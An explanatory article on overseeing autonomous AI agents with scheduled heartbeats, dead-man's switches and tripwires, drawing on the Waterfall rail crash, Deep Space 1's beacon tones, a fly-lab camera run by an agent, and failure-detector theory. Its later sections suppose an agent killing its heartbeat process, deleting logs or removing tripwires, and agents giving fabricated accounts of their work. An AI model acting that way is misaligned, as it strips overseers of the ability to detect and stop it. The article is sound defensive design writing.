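# Dead-man's switches and tripwires for overseeing autonomous AI agents

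## How scheduled reports and tripwires oversee an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a command shell, a web browser or a database. Agents can work for hours while nobody watches the individual steps, so the people responsible for them rely on signals. Two of the simplest are scheduled reports and tripwires. The agent must send scheduled reports at fixed times, whether or not anything has happened. A tripwire is an alarm that goes off when something happens that should not occur during the agent's permitted work. A dead-man's switch is a mechanism that acts when an expected signal stops. The overseer is the person, team or separate program that receives the agent's reports and alarms and can stop the agent.

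Both signals are older than AI, and neither requires any knowledge of how the agent's model works inside, which is most of their appeal. A computer can easily detect a missing message or a forbidden connection, but it is much harder for it to detect that an agent is doing its job badly.

### An alarm on silence

A company might run an agent every night to reconcile its invoices. The agent has permission to read two databases, one of invoices and one of bank payments. It matches the entries and lists any mismatches for the accounts staff to check in the morning. It must report every five minutes. The simplest report is a heartbeat, which shows only that its sender is running. A fuller report might include the number of invoices matched so far.

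Suppose the agent's server loses power at night. A company that relies on error messages won't find out, because the program that would have sent one has stopped. The company also gets no message if the operating system kills the agent for using too much memory, if the network link fails, or if the agent waits forever for a database to answer. In each case the night shift sees an empty screen, just as it would if the agent were working normally.

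A schedule removes that ambiguity. The 02:10 report arrives, but the 02:15 report does not. Reports sometimes run late for harmless reasons, so the company allows a grace period, say two minutes, before it counts a report as missing. At 02:17, a timer on another machine raises the alarm. Silence here means that a scheduled report is still missing when its grace period ends. A shorter interval or grace period brings the alarm sooner but causes more false alarms.

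The alarm does not show which fault occurred. A broken cable between a healthy agent and the timer sets it off just as a crash would. Programmers usually call this arrangement a heartbeat check or a watchdog timer, and some object to the name "dead-man's switch" for something that only sends an alert. Unlike an ordinary uptime monitor, which contacts a server at intervals and checks for a reply, a heartbeat check waits for the agent to send a signal.

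### Who falls silent

People use "dead-man's switch" both for a system that alerts the overseer when the agent stops reporting and for one that stops the agent when the overseer stops responding. The invoice agent could have both if it reported every five minutes and lost its database access every hour unless somebody on the night shift renewed it. Many spacecraft also respond to silence from their operators. Any valid command from Earth resets an onboard timer, and if the timer runs out, the craft works through a preset sequence, such as switching to a backup receiver, until a command gets through.

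An alert that an agent has gone silent helps only if somebody responds to it. Access that expires unless a person renews it stops the agent even when nobody is watching, but it also halts useful work whenever somebody forgets to renew it. A company frustrated by these interruptions may write a script that renews access automatically. The agent then keeps running, but the renewals no longer show that anyone is paying attention.

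In the original dead-man's switch, a person had to keep signalling to a machine. A steam locomotive carried a fireman beside the driver, who could almost always stop the train if the driver collapsed. Electric trams and metro trains made it practical for the driver to work alone, so builders fitted a handle or pedal that the driver had to keep pressed. If the driver let go, the power went off and the brakes came on. This design relies on the assumption that only a conscious driver can keep the pedal pressed, which proved false in New South Wales.

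### The Waterfall derailment

At about 7:14 a.m. on 31 January 2003, a four-car passenger train from Sydney to Port Kembla overturned on a curve two kilometres south of Waterfall station, killing the driver and six of the 47 passengers. *Waterfall*, the final report of the NSW Ministry of Transport's safety investigation, found it highly probable that the driver became incapacitated soon after leaving the station, with the power lever at maximum. The train kept accelerating and entered the curve, which had a 60 km/h limit, at about 117 km/h. A Special Commission of Inquiry under Peter McInerney concluded that the driver had a sudden cardiac arrest and that the weight of his legs held the dead-man's pedal down, according to the NSW State Archives' *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Accident*.

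To keep the dead-man's system on the train, a Tangara, from triggering the emergency brake, the driver had to either hold a twist grip on the power lever or keep a foot pedal in its middle position. Too much or too little pressure on the pedal would trigger the brake. Requiring a middle position makes a collapsing driver less likely to keep the pedal set by accident, but it was not enough for a heavy driver, and this one weighed about 118 kg. The investigators recruited three police officers who matched the driver's height and build to feign incapacity in a simulator. A driver of more than 110 kg with both feet forward on the pedal kept it set through the weight of the legs alone. Measurements on the pedals of six trains may partly explain this. Setting a pedal took roughly 84 to 96 newtons, but it then stayed set until the force dropped to between 39 and 54 newtons, about the weight of a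 4 to 5.5 kg load.

So the signal of life continued throughout the runaway. Investigators tested the dead-man's components after the crash and found that they worked correctly. Drivers had checked the system daily, and at the 90-day inspection an engineer pressed the pedal until an indicator lit up. The system exists only for when the driver is unconscious, but those checks showed that it registers a pressed pedal, not what it registers in that situation.

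In November 1988 an instructor at the State Rail Authority, which ran the trains, had warned it in writing that "the weight of my legs will hold the deadman during motoring". The manufacturer first replied that it could not reproduce the effect, then conceded in March 1991 that it was theoretically possible for a driver heavier than 115 kg. The instructor had also found that a foot jammed under the cab heater would keep the pedal down. Railway Gazette wrote that three successive safety reports confirmed this, and by McInerney's account management filed and forgot them. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, noted in another rail investigation that the weight of the lower leg can sometimes hold such a pedal down whether or not the driver is incapacitated. The State Rail Authority had based other precautions, including its medical standards for drivers, on the assumption that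 the dead-man's system was infallible, so the system's flaw weakened those precautions too.

The human backup was a guard in the rear cab, who had an emergency brake within reach. About 70 seconds passed between the application of full power and the overturning, but he did not try to use the brake. He realised the train was out of control only when it failed to brake at the usual place, and by then it was too late. Nobody had trained him to recognise a runaway, and some guards were reluctant to challenge a driver at all. Speeding on that stretch was also common. In the week to 31 January, 77 of 209 trains had covered it at an average speed they could have reached only by exceeding the limits.

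### A fresh response

Railways already had a partial remedy, the vigilance device, which requires the driver to do something at intervals. In one common European design, the driver holds down a pedal for 30 seconds and must then briefly release it. The weight of an incapacitated driver's leg could keep the pedal down, but could not release it and press it again on cue. The NSW Ministry of Transport describes devices that go through a cycle of waiting, showing a warning light, sounding an alarm and finally applying the brakes if the driver has neither carried out certain tasks nor acknowledged the warning.

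The Tangara had no such device. A study for the Special Commission found that one of the type fitted to a recently modified fleet of intercity trains would have prevented the accident, though narrowly. The investigators estimated that it would have cut the train's speed by at least 10 km/h in under 70 seconds. That would bring 117 km/h to just below the roughly 110 km/h at which the train would overturn on that curve. They also warned that on other track a train could reach a dangerous speed in less time than the shortest vigilance cycle, so a vigilance device cannot fully replace a dead-man's system. The ATSB doubted that vigilance controls would work as well on busy metropolitan lines, given the dense traffic and drivers' workload. The Special Commission recommended that every train have at least two independent engineering defences against an incapacitated driver. *Status of Waterfall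 rail accident recommendations* (2018), published by the national rail regulator, ONRSR, lists that recommendation as closed and implemented.

The same weakness is easy to build into software. Programmers often let a small background process send the heartbeat because that is the least work. If the invoice agent gets stuck on a database query, the background process still sends the overseer a heartbeat every five minutes until morning. A report guards against this only if the agent has to do something current to produce it, such as naming the last invoice it matched or answering a question the overseer has just sent. Even then, the report shows only that the agent can still respond, not that its work is correct or its account of that work is true.

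### Tripwires, scope and permission

Scheduled reports don't help against an agent that is running normally but doing something it should not. The invoice agent could send every report on time while it copied the company's payroll. To catch this, the company might set a tripwire on any attempt by the agent's account to open a third database, and another on any connection from the agent's server to an address outside the company. It could also plant a decoy, a fake file, credential or service that no legitimate task needs, so that any use of it raises an alarm. A typical decoy is a file that appears to hold administrator passwords.

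In *Superintelligence* (2014), an early statement of the idea for AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed tripwires that would monitor an advanced AI system and shut it down if they detected signs of dangerous behaviour. He grouped them with other ways of limiting what a system can do, such as boxing (confining it) and stunting (deliberately restricting its abilities). Unlike Bostrom's tripwires, many of the alarms in use today only detect such signs, and somebody else has to stop the system.

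*Superintelligence 13*, a post for an online reading group on the book, objects that such methods seem only to stall a superintelligence. They provide no way to use it safely at full capacity, and someone less careful may meanwhile build an unconstrained system that overtakes it. The post adds that this may be too pessimistic. The objection is strong against tripwires as a lasting answer to superintelligence, but it matters much less for the invoice agent. The company wants that agent to stop so that a person can look at what happened, and the worst result is a late list of mismatches.

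In AI policy, "tripwire" can also mean a level of capability, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a chemical or biological weapon, that triggers a commitment by the developer (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Evaluators look for that kind of tripwire by testing the model, whereas the tripwires that oversee a working agent respond to its actions.

To set a tripwire, the company has to know the agent's scope, which is the set of systems, data and actions it is authorised to use for its task. Scope is easy to confuse with permission, which is whatever the computer systems will let the agent do. The invoice agent's scope is to read two databases. If an administrator gave it an old account that can also change records in both and open the payroll, its permission would be far wider than its scope.

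This difference determines what an alarm can catch. The simplest tripwire is an alert on refused requests, since the database already logs each refusal. With the old account, however, the database would refuse nothing. The agent could read the payroll or delete a thousand invoices, and the log would show successful operations by a valid user. To catch that, somebody has to write down the agent's scope in a form that a program can compare with its actions. The account can also allow too little. If the administrator forgets to give the agent access to the payments database, its requests will be refused all night while it tries to do what the company asked.

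### Four outcomes and two delays

Each signal can be right or wrong in two ways. In the invoice example the combinations look like this.

| Outcome | Scheduled report | Tripwire |
|---|---|---|
| True alarm | The agent crashes and its report does not arrive | The agent tries to open the payroll and the alarm goes off |
| False alarm | The agent works normally, but a network fault holds up its report | Staff have moved the invoices to a new server that the alarm rules do not list |
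| Miss | The agent hangs while a background process keeps sending heartbeats | The agent deletes invoices with a valid account and no rule covers deletion |
| Correct quiet | Reports arrive on time and the agent is working | The agent reads only its two databases |

A false alarm is one set off by permitted and harmless activity, while a miss is a failure or an out-of-scope action that raises no alarm. The signal's precision is the share of its alarms that are real, and it largely determines whether people keep responding. Misses are harder to count because the overseer sees the same silence when an alarm fails as when nothing is wrong. The practical way to detect them is to stage a failure or an out-of-scope action, such as cutting the power to a test agent or having one open the payroll, and check whether the alarm goes off. The simulator tests at Petersham did this for the Tangara's pedal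 after the accident.

Often no threshold works well. The Tangara train had no device to warn the guard of excessive speed. An alarm set at the speed limit would have sounded on at least a third of the trains on that stretch, and guards would soon have learned to ignore it. One set at the speed at which the train would overturn would have sounded too late to help.

The detection delay is the time from the event to the alarm, and the response delay is the time from the alarm to the moment the agent stops. For example, if the invoice agent opens the payroll at 02:11, an alarm at 02:12 means a detection delay of one minute, and cutting off the agent's access at 02:40 means a response delay of 28 minutes. Engineers can usually shorten the detection delay with better software. The response delay depends on who is awake, whether that person believes the alarm and whether they have the authority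 to act.

The response to the Waterfall train crash shows that people can be slow to act even with good information. By 7:18, four minutes after the crash, the rail control centre knew that the overhead power was off in the area, there was a track failure and the driver was not answering. The NSW Ministry of Transport judged this sufficient to raise the alarm about the train and locate it. But controllers had no criterion for assessing the information, and none of the six people who became involved took the lead. Because the control centre was slow to recognise an emergency, staff followed the normal procedure for a power loss and tried to restore current to the fallen wires while passengers were climbing out of the wreck.

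### Keeping the alarm out of the agent's reach

Another flaw in the Tangara's pedal was its position at the driver's feet. Under the desk in the train's rear cab, investigators found marks that matched the stick of a signal flag, wedged in to hold the pedal in its middle position. They found similar marks in all 29 of the other Tangara cars they sampled at random. In eight of those cars, somebody had added a gum-like substance, apparently to give the stick a better grip. Maintenance workers may have left some of the marks, but the investigators thought it more likely that some drivers had deliberately circumvented the pedal. According to the NSW State Archives summary, the Special Commission ruled out deliberate conduct by the driver as a cause of the accident. The drivers who used the stick may not have meant any harm, since some had complained of strain injuries from the controls.

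An AI agent could disable its own monitoring for equally ordinary reasons. If the invoice agent can manage processes on its server, it might free memory by ending the process that sends heartbeats, or free disk space by deleting a log. An agent pursuing a harmful goal would have a stronger reason to remove its tripwires, and could do so if it had full control of the hardware they ran on. In both cases, the remedy is to keep the timer, the alarm rules and the stored reports on a separate machine, under an account that the agent cannot use. The agent should be able to add reports but not edit or delete them, change the schedule, or choose who gets the alert. The overseer should also be able to stop the agent by revoking its database account or cutting off its server, without relying on it to obey a message.

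Separation also protects against accidents. A timer on the agent's own server would lose power together with the agent at 02:11, and no alarm would follow. The Waterfall investigators similarly had no data from the train's two loggers, which nobody had switched on because commissioning was incomplete. They calculated the train's speed from the records of the signal box at Wollongong, which had logged its passage over each section of track without relying on onboard equipment.

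## Deep Space 1: an autonomous spacecraft that reported by tones

NASA launched the Deep Space 1 spacecraft on 24 October 1998 to test twelve new technologies, including an ion engine and software that could navigate without help from Earth. Another was beacon monitoring, a cheaper way for a spacecraft to report its condition. Operators of deep-space probes usually downloaded engineering data, such as temperatures and voltages, every day or several times a week, and most of the time the data showed that nothing was wrong. Deep Space 1 carried software that checked the readings on board and chose one of four radio tones to indicate how urgently the spacecraft needed contact.

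The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the mission, used tones mainly to save money. NASA's Deep Space Network, the large antennas that communicate with distant spacecraft, could not serve all the missions NASA was planning, and new missions had to pay for their antenna time. A small antenna can receive a tone in minutes. *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, by DeCoste, Finley and colleagues, warns against thinking of the tone as a small amount of telemetry, because people can then easily argue for a little more. It treats the tone as a command from the spacecraft to the ground team.

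### Four tones and their absence

| Signal | Condition of the spacecraft | What the ground team should do |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Everything is working as expected | Nothing |
| Interesting | Something unusual but not urgent has happened, such as a device resetting to clear an error | Make contact when convenient |
| Important | The condition could get worse or data could be lost, for example because memory is nearly full | Make contact within a certain time |
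| Urgent | A critical part has failed and the spacecraft cannot recover by itself | Intervene immediately |
| No tone | The beacon system is off, the antenna is not pointing at Earth, or a fault has blocked the tone | Find out why |

Graded reports only work if both sides agree in advance what each grade requires. Before the launch, Sue, Wyatt and colleagues suggested in *A New Approach in Spacecraft Monitoring* that the three grades of trouble have deadlines of two weeks, one week and two days. An event's grade can also change. A device reset might be urgent early in a mission, when nobody expects it, but only interesting a year later, so the designers kept the grades in an easily edited table. The invoice agent could use grades too, with one message for a normal night, another for a few illegible invoices, and a third for a lost database connection that somebody must fix before morning.

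Sue and colleagues planned to investigate a missing tone in the same way as the most urgent message. The team would check its own equipment first, then search for the spacecraft with larger antennas. In *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations of the DS1 Beacon Monitor*, Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues considered a looser rule, since an autonomous spacecraft may have more important tasks than reporting that it is well. Under that rule, the team would accept a few missed tones but not several days without one, and would need the history of earlier tones to interpret a gap.

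They also described a proposal for SIRTF, an infrared telescope, to send a tone only when it had a problem. Ground stations would have listened every two hours instead of every twelve, cutting the longest wait to learn of a problem by ten hours. But silence could have meant either that the telescope was healthy or that it was too badly damaged to transmit. An agent that sends only error messages has the same drawback.

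### From a sensor reading to a pager message

The software on Deep Space 1 monitored 76 channels of data, including 35 temperatures and 22 power readings. It first worked out what the spacecraft was doing, such as cruising, thrusting or manoeuvring, because a reading that is normal in one activity may be alarming in another. It then compared each reading with the high and low limits for that activity, and could also check averages and rates of change. A reading outside its limits started what the engineers called an episode, and the software set the tone to "interesting" or "important", depending on the limits. If the spacecraft's main fault-protection software met a fault it could not correct, it put the craft into standby, which was designed to set the tone to "urgent".

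The radio then transmitted a pair of tones, one on each side of its central frequency. Their distance from the centre identified the message, from 20 kHz for "nominal" to 35 kHz for "urgent" in steps of 5 kHz. A station at Goldstone in California passed the signal to a detector at JPL, which measured the energy at each of the four spacings and compared the strongest with a threshold. If the strongest was below it, the result was "no signal". Otherwise the team received the message by email or pager.

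This method works with very weak signals. The spacecraft's inexpensive oscillator drifted with temperature, which makes it hard for an ordinary data receiver to lock on. The tone detector worked without locking on. It split the recording into short slices, calculated the spectrum of each, shifted the spectra to cancel the drift and added them together, so the tones stood out from the noise. Sue and colleagues calculated that the tones could be about 15 decibels weaker than a conventional data signal, or roughly 30 times weaker. A tone is also hard to misread, because a drift that moves both halves of the pair together doesn't change the spacing between them.

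### Testing the radio and the judgement

In the first test, on 6 January 1999, controllers bypassed the health software and commanded all four tones directly, and the detector found them in the right order. In April the team ran three tests of the whole chain, in which the onboard software set the tone and nobody told the engineer at the detector which one to expect. The detector identified the tone each time, though it was "interesting" in all three tests. The team declared the technology fully validated in July.

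However, the frequency of Deep Space 1's signal was often several kilohertz away from the prediction, and engineers had to correct for this by hand, which a low-cost monitoring service would have to do automatically. In one experiment the spacecraft began transmitting before it had risen above the antenna's horizon, so a healthy craft would have appeared silent. More seriously, the team never enabled the software that was supposed to set the urgent tone when the spacecraft entered standby. The flight showed that the radio could send that tone and that the ground could recognise it. It did not test whether a real emergency would produce the tone, although one of the project's targets was 95% accuracy in selecting the tone in urgent conditions.

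The onboard health checks caused more trouble than the radio. When the team first switched on the limit checks, on 19 February, several channels went into alarm. The team had written many of the limits in physical units, but the computer stored the readings as raw numbers. In March, sensors that could only produce values from 0 to 255 showed negative readings, because the flight software treated the values as signed numbers and read 128 to 255 as −128 to −1.

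Suppose a healthy sensor ranges from 100 to 200. With that error, a reading of 120 stays 120 but a reading of 150 becomes −106. To accept every healthy reading, a single pair of limits would have to run from −128 to 127, which is the full range, so the check would never raise an alarm. Somebody who widened the limits to stop the false alarms would have disabled the check without noticing. The team instead found the cause and later uploaded a workaround.

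False alarms continued as the spacecraft moved away from the Sun and its temperatures fell. When it turned to photograph asteroids for navigation, its power and temperature readings also left their normal ranges. The engineers responsible confirmed that these readings were abnormal but expected. In September the team extended the "manoeuvre" limits to cover these turns.

The experiment also tried limits for ten temperature sensors that a statistical network had learned from normal data. These limits raised three alarms during the main mission. Navigation turns explained two, and the third was still unexplained when DeCoste and colleagues reported. In a ground test, however, the learned limits caught a heater that had switched on unexpectedly during a manoeuvre, although nobody had described that situation to the software.

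SpaceDaily noted in 1999 that human experts were still monitoring the spacecraft in parallel during the flight. The team therefore did not have to rely on this system, and could compare the software's assessment with their own.

### Good news from a faulty judge

A tone carries only the spacecraft's own assessment. If a limit is too wide, or the failing part has no sensor, the software sends the "nominal" tone despite the fault, and better antennas on the ground cannot correct the error. A false "nominal" can result from something as simple as a number stored in the wrong format, without the fabricated accounts that language-model agents can produce.

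JPL originally planned to let the fault-protection software select the tones, but separated tone selection from fault protection in a redesign about 18 months before launch. DeCoste and colleagues conceded that their own checks were much less sophisticated than the fault-protection checks, and recommended that future missions integrate the two completely. This should improve the choice of tone, but the tone would then fail to report any problem that fault protection missed.

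A tone could also be out of date. In the scheme Sue and colleagues described, the spacecraft would repeat the same message every day until its condition changed or the ground reset it. If the health-checking program froze after choosing "nominal", the tone alone would not reveal the failure. The invoice agent's background process has the same flaw, because it keeps sending heartbeats while the agent hangs.

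Outside observations can catch some of these errors. During one experiment, the tones changed at slightly different times than the engineers had independently predicted. The discrepancy led them to an error of 18 to 19 seconds in the conversion of the spacecraft's clock, although the spacecraft was not reporting a clock fault.

### The summary behind the tone

A tone requesting contact carried no details of what had gone wrong, so the software also prepared a summary for the next full radio session. Deep Space 1 sent the most important data first, starting with an overview of events since the last contact, including the number of limit violations and the changes of operating mode. It then sent "episodes", which contained readings from the sensor that had crossed its limit and from related sensors for the minutes before and after. Occasional snapshots of every sensor followed, then data on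 events that engineers had asked about in advance. The summary was meant to fit everything relevant into one session of four to eight hours.

The episodes were too coarse at first, with only ten samples taken two minutes apart, so the team planned to double the number of samples and take them every six seconds. A deeper limitation is that the software used the same limits to set the tone and to select what to record in detail. An event that crossed no limit would appear only in the snapshots, which is a good reason to collect them even when nothing seems wrong. An agent's overseer could likewise ask for a random sample of the agent's actions along with those the agent flagged.

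The engineers who were supposed to use the summaries were slow to adapt. When asked for limits suited to each activity, they generally supplied one set and told the beacon team to apply it to everything. They also could not easily access the data during the main mission, because the full viewing tools ran only on the beacon team's workstation.

### What the tones would save

DeCoste and colleagues estimated the savings for an extended mission with an eight-hour session every Monday and a four-hour status check in midweek. A half-hour beacon session would replace each midweek check, and the team hoped to drop every other Monday session. Over four weeks, antenna time would fall from 48 hours to 18 and its cost from $29,198 to $10,950. Sixteen of the 30 hours saved depend on dropping those Monday sessions, which the project thought possible but had not yet settled.

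The estimate of staff savings is much weaker. JPL's *Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Reports* put the operations team at about 50 full-time posts, including the people supporting the experiments. The beacon project had aimed to show that it could cut routine operations costs by at least 25%, but it could not calculate the savings because the main mission never used the tones operationally. DeCoste and colleagues called the labour savings substantial but gave no figure.

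Beacon monitoring could also reduce risk by revealing problems sooner. Standby mode shut down the ion engine, and losing more than a few weeks of thrust would make the spacecraft miss its target asteroid. With one telemetry session a week, the engine might be off for a week before anyone knew. A tone between sessions could cut that to a few days.

The response delay was harder to shorten. Sherwood and colleagues wanted somebody to acknowledge every notification within a set time, and DeCoste and colleagues described a future system that would contact team members in turn until one replied. But the Deep Space Network still scheduled its antennas by prior agreement, so after a worrying tone somebody would have to request a session by hand. The problem remained in 2023, when *A Demand Access System for Deep Space Operations*, by Sanchez Net, Richards and colleagues, addressed it again. Jay Wyatt,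 who had led the beacon experiment, was a co-author.

### New Horizons in hibernation

NASA's New Horizons, which flew past Pluto in 2015, used tones for years of routine operation. During long cruises, much of the spacecraft is unpowered, while its flight computer monitors its health and transmits a tone once a week. NASA describes seven possible tones, a green one for "all's well" and several shades of red. In about 250 weeks of hibernation between 2007 and 2014, the team saw only a handful of reds, which showed that the system could report trouble.

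New Horizons kept the fixed schedule, so a missing tone is still informative. It also sends health data about once a month, so engineers can check the readings behind the green tones. Between those downloads they rely on the spacecraft's automated assessment, as the Deep Space 1 team would have. This arrangement suits a spacecraft that is doing very little, but an agent that changes records all night can do more damage between detailed reports.

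### When the spacecraft receives nothing

In the design that Sue and colleagues described, the ground did not acknowledge beacon tones, so the spacecraft could not tell whether they had been received. The command-loss timer is a dead-man's switch in the opposite direction, which lets the spacecraft respond to silence from Earth. Every valid command from Earth resets the timer. If it runs out, the software may change the receiver, the antenna or the direction in which the spacecraft points. Stopping would be a sensible default for the invoice agent, but it would not restore contact with a spacecraft.

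The timer runs out whether the receiver has broken or operators have had nothing to send. Hibernation makes this worse, because operators must either set the timer to outlast months of planned silence or occasionally send a command just to reset it.

Voyager 2's timer raised both a false alarm and a real one in April 1978. Controllers sent no command for a week, so the timer switched the spacecraft to its backup receiver, which turned out to have a fault that kept it from following changes in the signal's frequency. The software later switched back to the main receiver, which soon failed for good. After another week without a command, the timer selected the backup again, and this time controllers got through by adjusting their transmission frequency to suit it.

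## A laboratory instrument that stopped recording for 51 hours

Biologists who study growth in fruit flies often need to know when each larva forms its pupal case. Injured larvae delay this step while their tissues regenerate, so the length of the delay measures regeneration. Somebody usually has to visit the incubator every few hours, including nights and weekends, to count the new cases. *Big Brains, Tiny Board* (Sadler, Graham and Worley, 2026) describes Pupavision, a camera system costing $45 to $75 in parts that monitors the vials instead.

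Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, helps to run the instrument. It runs on a single-board computer attached to the camera, while the model behind it runs in the cloud. The agent wrote much of the instrument's software and improved the camera settings. Once a day it receives a prompt to check the age of the newest image, the free disk space, the network connection and any failed services, and to repair what it can.

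The failure happened during development, when the program that saved images got them from the live video service. Stopping that service during unrelated work on the dashboard also stopped the recording. Nothing restarted it, and 51 hours passed before anyone noticed. At the later pilot's rate of one image every ten minutes, that would be 306 missing images. In the three vials the team analysed from the pilot, the time by which half the selected pupae had formed ranged from 16 to 31 hours after recording began, so a 51-hour gap at the start would have hidden all three results.

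Nobody was expecting a message from the camera, so nobody missed one.

### The repair and the 26-day run

The team moved the recording into a separate, simple program that reads the camera directly and saves the images without needing the agent, the model or the internet. The operating system restarts the program if it crashes. The team also added a check for stalled recording and an external heartbeat, in which the board regularly signals a separate service that messages the researcher's phone when the signals stop.

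A restart cannot fix a power cut, a broken camera or a full disk, so a person needs to know about them. The heartbeat would detect all three if the program sent it only after saving a valid image.

On 5 June 2026 the team began a 26-day pilot run in an incubator. The camera kept recording during the eleven days when the agent was logged out, which is good evidence that recording no longer depended on the agent. The run produced about 3,580 images, fewer than the 3,744 expected from one every ten minutes for 26 full days. Sadler and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the first and last days may simply have been incomplete.

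The run is much weaker evidence about the alarm. The paper gives no check-in interval and reports no test of the phone message, so it is unclear how long a second outage would have lasted. In the design it describes, only the recording program checks in with the external service. The agent could not have done its daily checks while it was logged out, but the recording continued, so the missed checks would not have triggered an alert. A lab that relied on those checks would need the agent to send its own check-ins too.

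### Why a slow agent looks like a dead one

Any such service needs a rule for how long to wait. Computer scientists worked on this problem long before AI agents existed. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) describes a failure detector as a component that keeps a list of the processes it suspects have crashed. The paper defines detectors by two properties, completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every process that crashes. Accuracy limits the mistakes it makes about processes still running.

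A useless detector can easily achieve either property alone. It is complete if it always suspects everything, and perfectly accurate if it never suspects anything.

No detector can guarantee both if there is no limit on how long a message or a computing step may take. Suppose the overseer declares the invoice agent dead after an hour without a report. The agent may have crashed at the start of the hour, or it may be working normally but its next report will take 61 minutes to arrive. The overseer receives nothing during that hour in either case, so any rule must give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one. Waiting two hours doesn't help, because the delay could be 121 minutes. Most real delays are much shorter, but an agent waiting for a cloud model or a busy database can easily pause for longer than planned.

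Chandra and Toueg therefore accepted that detectors make mistakes and asked how good they need to be. They proved that a group of computers can agree on a decision even if the detector never stops making mistakes. This works if most of the computers keep working, another computer eventually suspects each crashed one, and the group eventually stops suspecting at least one working computer. Mistakes can delay a decision, or prevent one if the detector doesn't meet the last two conditions, but they can't make members reach conflicting decisions.

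That is also a good aim when responding to a silent agent. Holding back new work or requesting another report does little harm if the agent turns out to be healthy, but if a second agent is given its half-finished invoices, both agents might process them.

Chandra and Toueg also described an adaptive timeout. If a report arrives from a process on the list of suspected crashes, the detector removes the process and waits longer for it next time. This reduces repeated false alarms, but a detector that only lengthens its timeouts becomes slower to notice a real crash.

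A promise to detect a failure "eventually" is too vague for a company that wants to know the same night. Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, proposed measuring the detection time, the time between mistakes and the duration of each mistake. The share of time a detector is right is not enough, because two detectors with the same share can make mistakes at different rates. A detector that wrongly suspects a healthy agent for four minutes in every 16 is right 75% of the time, and so is one that does it for one minute in every four, but the second sends the night shift four times as many false alarms.

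They also found a flaw in the most common design, which restarts its timer whenever a report arrives. A report that arrives unusually fast starts the next countdown early, which makes a false alarm more likely. They solved this by tying the deadlines to the sending schedule. The invoice company does the same when it expects the 02:15 report by 02:17, no matter when the 02:10 report arrived.

In their worked example, the detector must detect a crash within 30 seconds and make at most one mistake a month, on a network that loses 1% of messages. Sending a heartbeat about every ten seconds, with a deadline about 20 seconds after each is due, meets these requirements. Three heartbeats could then arrive before the alarm, though the third would arrive just before it.

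### Suspicion by degrees

A fixed deadline gives a yes or a no. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, proposed a detector whose output is a level of suspicion that rises for as long as the silence lasts. It records the gaps between recent reports and calculates their average and spread. Assuming that the gaps follow a normal distribution, it then works out the probability p that a working sender's next report would take even longer than the present wait. The level of suspicion is

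φ = −log₁₀(p)

An overseer who acts when φ reaches 1 should be wrong about 10% of the time, compared with 1% at φ = 2 and 0.1% at φ = 3.

Suppose the invoice agent's reports arrive every five minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds. The level reaches 1 after 5 minutes 26 seconds of silence, 2 after 5 minutes 47 seconds and 3 after 6 minutes 2 seconds. If the network becomes erratic and the standard deviation grows to 60 seconds, the level takes just over eight minutes to reach 3.

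Different levels can trigger different responses. In an example from Hayashibara and colleagues, a program that distributes jobs first stops sending new jobs to the silent computer, then gives its unfinished jobs to other computers, and finally removes it from the list of workers. Unlike Deep Space 1's tones, these levels are set by the receiver, so even a dead sender can trigger the highest one.

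Programmers still use the method. Apache Pekko's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*, part of a distributed-programming toolkit's manual, gives one second as the default interval between heartbeats. Hazelcast's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*, from a data platform's documentation, describes how the detector waits longer when the network becomes slow or unreliable. But if an agent slows down gradually, the detector will also tolerate longer silences from it.

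Hayashibara and colleagues tested the idea for a week with a computer in Switzerland that sent about ten heartbeats a second to one in Japan. The probabilities were much too optimistic. A φ of 8 should mean one mistake in 100 million, but single lost heartbeats kept causing false suspicions until the threshold was somewhere between 8 and 12. A normal distribution can describe small variations in delay, but not a lost message, which doubles the gap at once. φ is therefore safer to use for ranking silences than as a literal probability. Neither computer failed during the week, so the researchers measured false alarms directly but could only estimate how long a real crash would take to detect.

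### Two misses or three

The simpler rule of counting missed reports has the same trade-off. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents that each report every five minutes, and an alarm sounds when an agent misses three reports in a row, with no grace period. If an agent stops just after sending a report, it misses its third deadline 15 minutes later, and the alarm sounds then. If it stops just before a report is due, it misses the first deadline almost immediately, and the alarm sounds after about 10 minutes.

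Each agent sends 288 reports a day, which makes 288,000 for the company. If the network loses 1% of them at random, the chance of losing three in a row is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Multiplying this by 288,000 gives about 0.3 false alarms a day.

| Misses before the alarm | Time from failure to alarm | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 5 minutes | about 2,900 |
| 2 | 5 to 10 minutes | about 29 |
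| 3 | 10 to 15 minutes | about 0.3 |
| 4 | 15 to 20 minutes | about 0.003 |

Requiring one more miss delays the alarm by five minutes and removes 99% of the false alarms. If ten of the agents crash every day, about 97% of alarms after three misses are real, compared with about 26% after two. Most people would soon ignore an alarm set to two misses.

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for reporting the state of AI agents, sets the limit at 2.5 intervals. With five-minute reports, the alarm would come 12.5 minutes after the last one, so two lost reports in a row would trigger it. If 1% of reports were lost at random, 1,000 agents would again produce about 29 false alarms a day, or more than 800 with the ten-second interval in the draft's examples. Real losses should be much rarer, because the protocol uses HTTP connections, which normally resend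 lost data.

### One outage, a thousand alarms

These figures assume that losing one report doesn't make losing another more likely. Chen and colleagues stated this assumption and noted that it holds only if heartbeats are far enough apart. It did not hold over the link between Switzerland and Japan, which lost about 23,000 of 5.8 million heartbeats (0.4%) in only 814 bursts. The longest burst lasted about two minutes and included 1,093 heartbeats. If the losses had been independent, the week would probably not have contained three lost heartbeats in a row.

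Reports sent every five minutes are fairly safe from that kind of interruption, since a two-minute gap can remove at most one report from each agent. But spacing reports out doesn't prevent false alarms when agents share a connection that fails for longer. If the link to the timer fails for 15 minutes, every agent misses three reports and the company gets 1,000 false alarms, more than random loss would produce in nine years.

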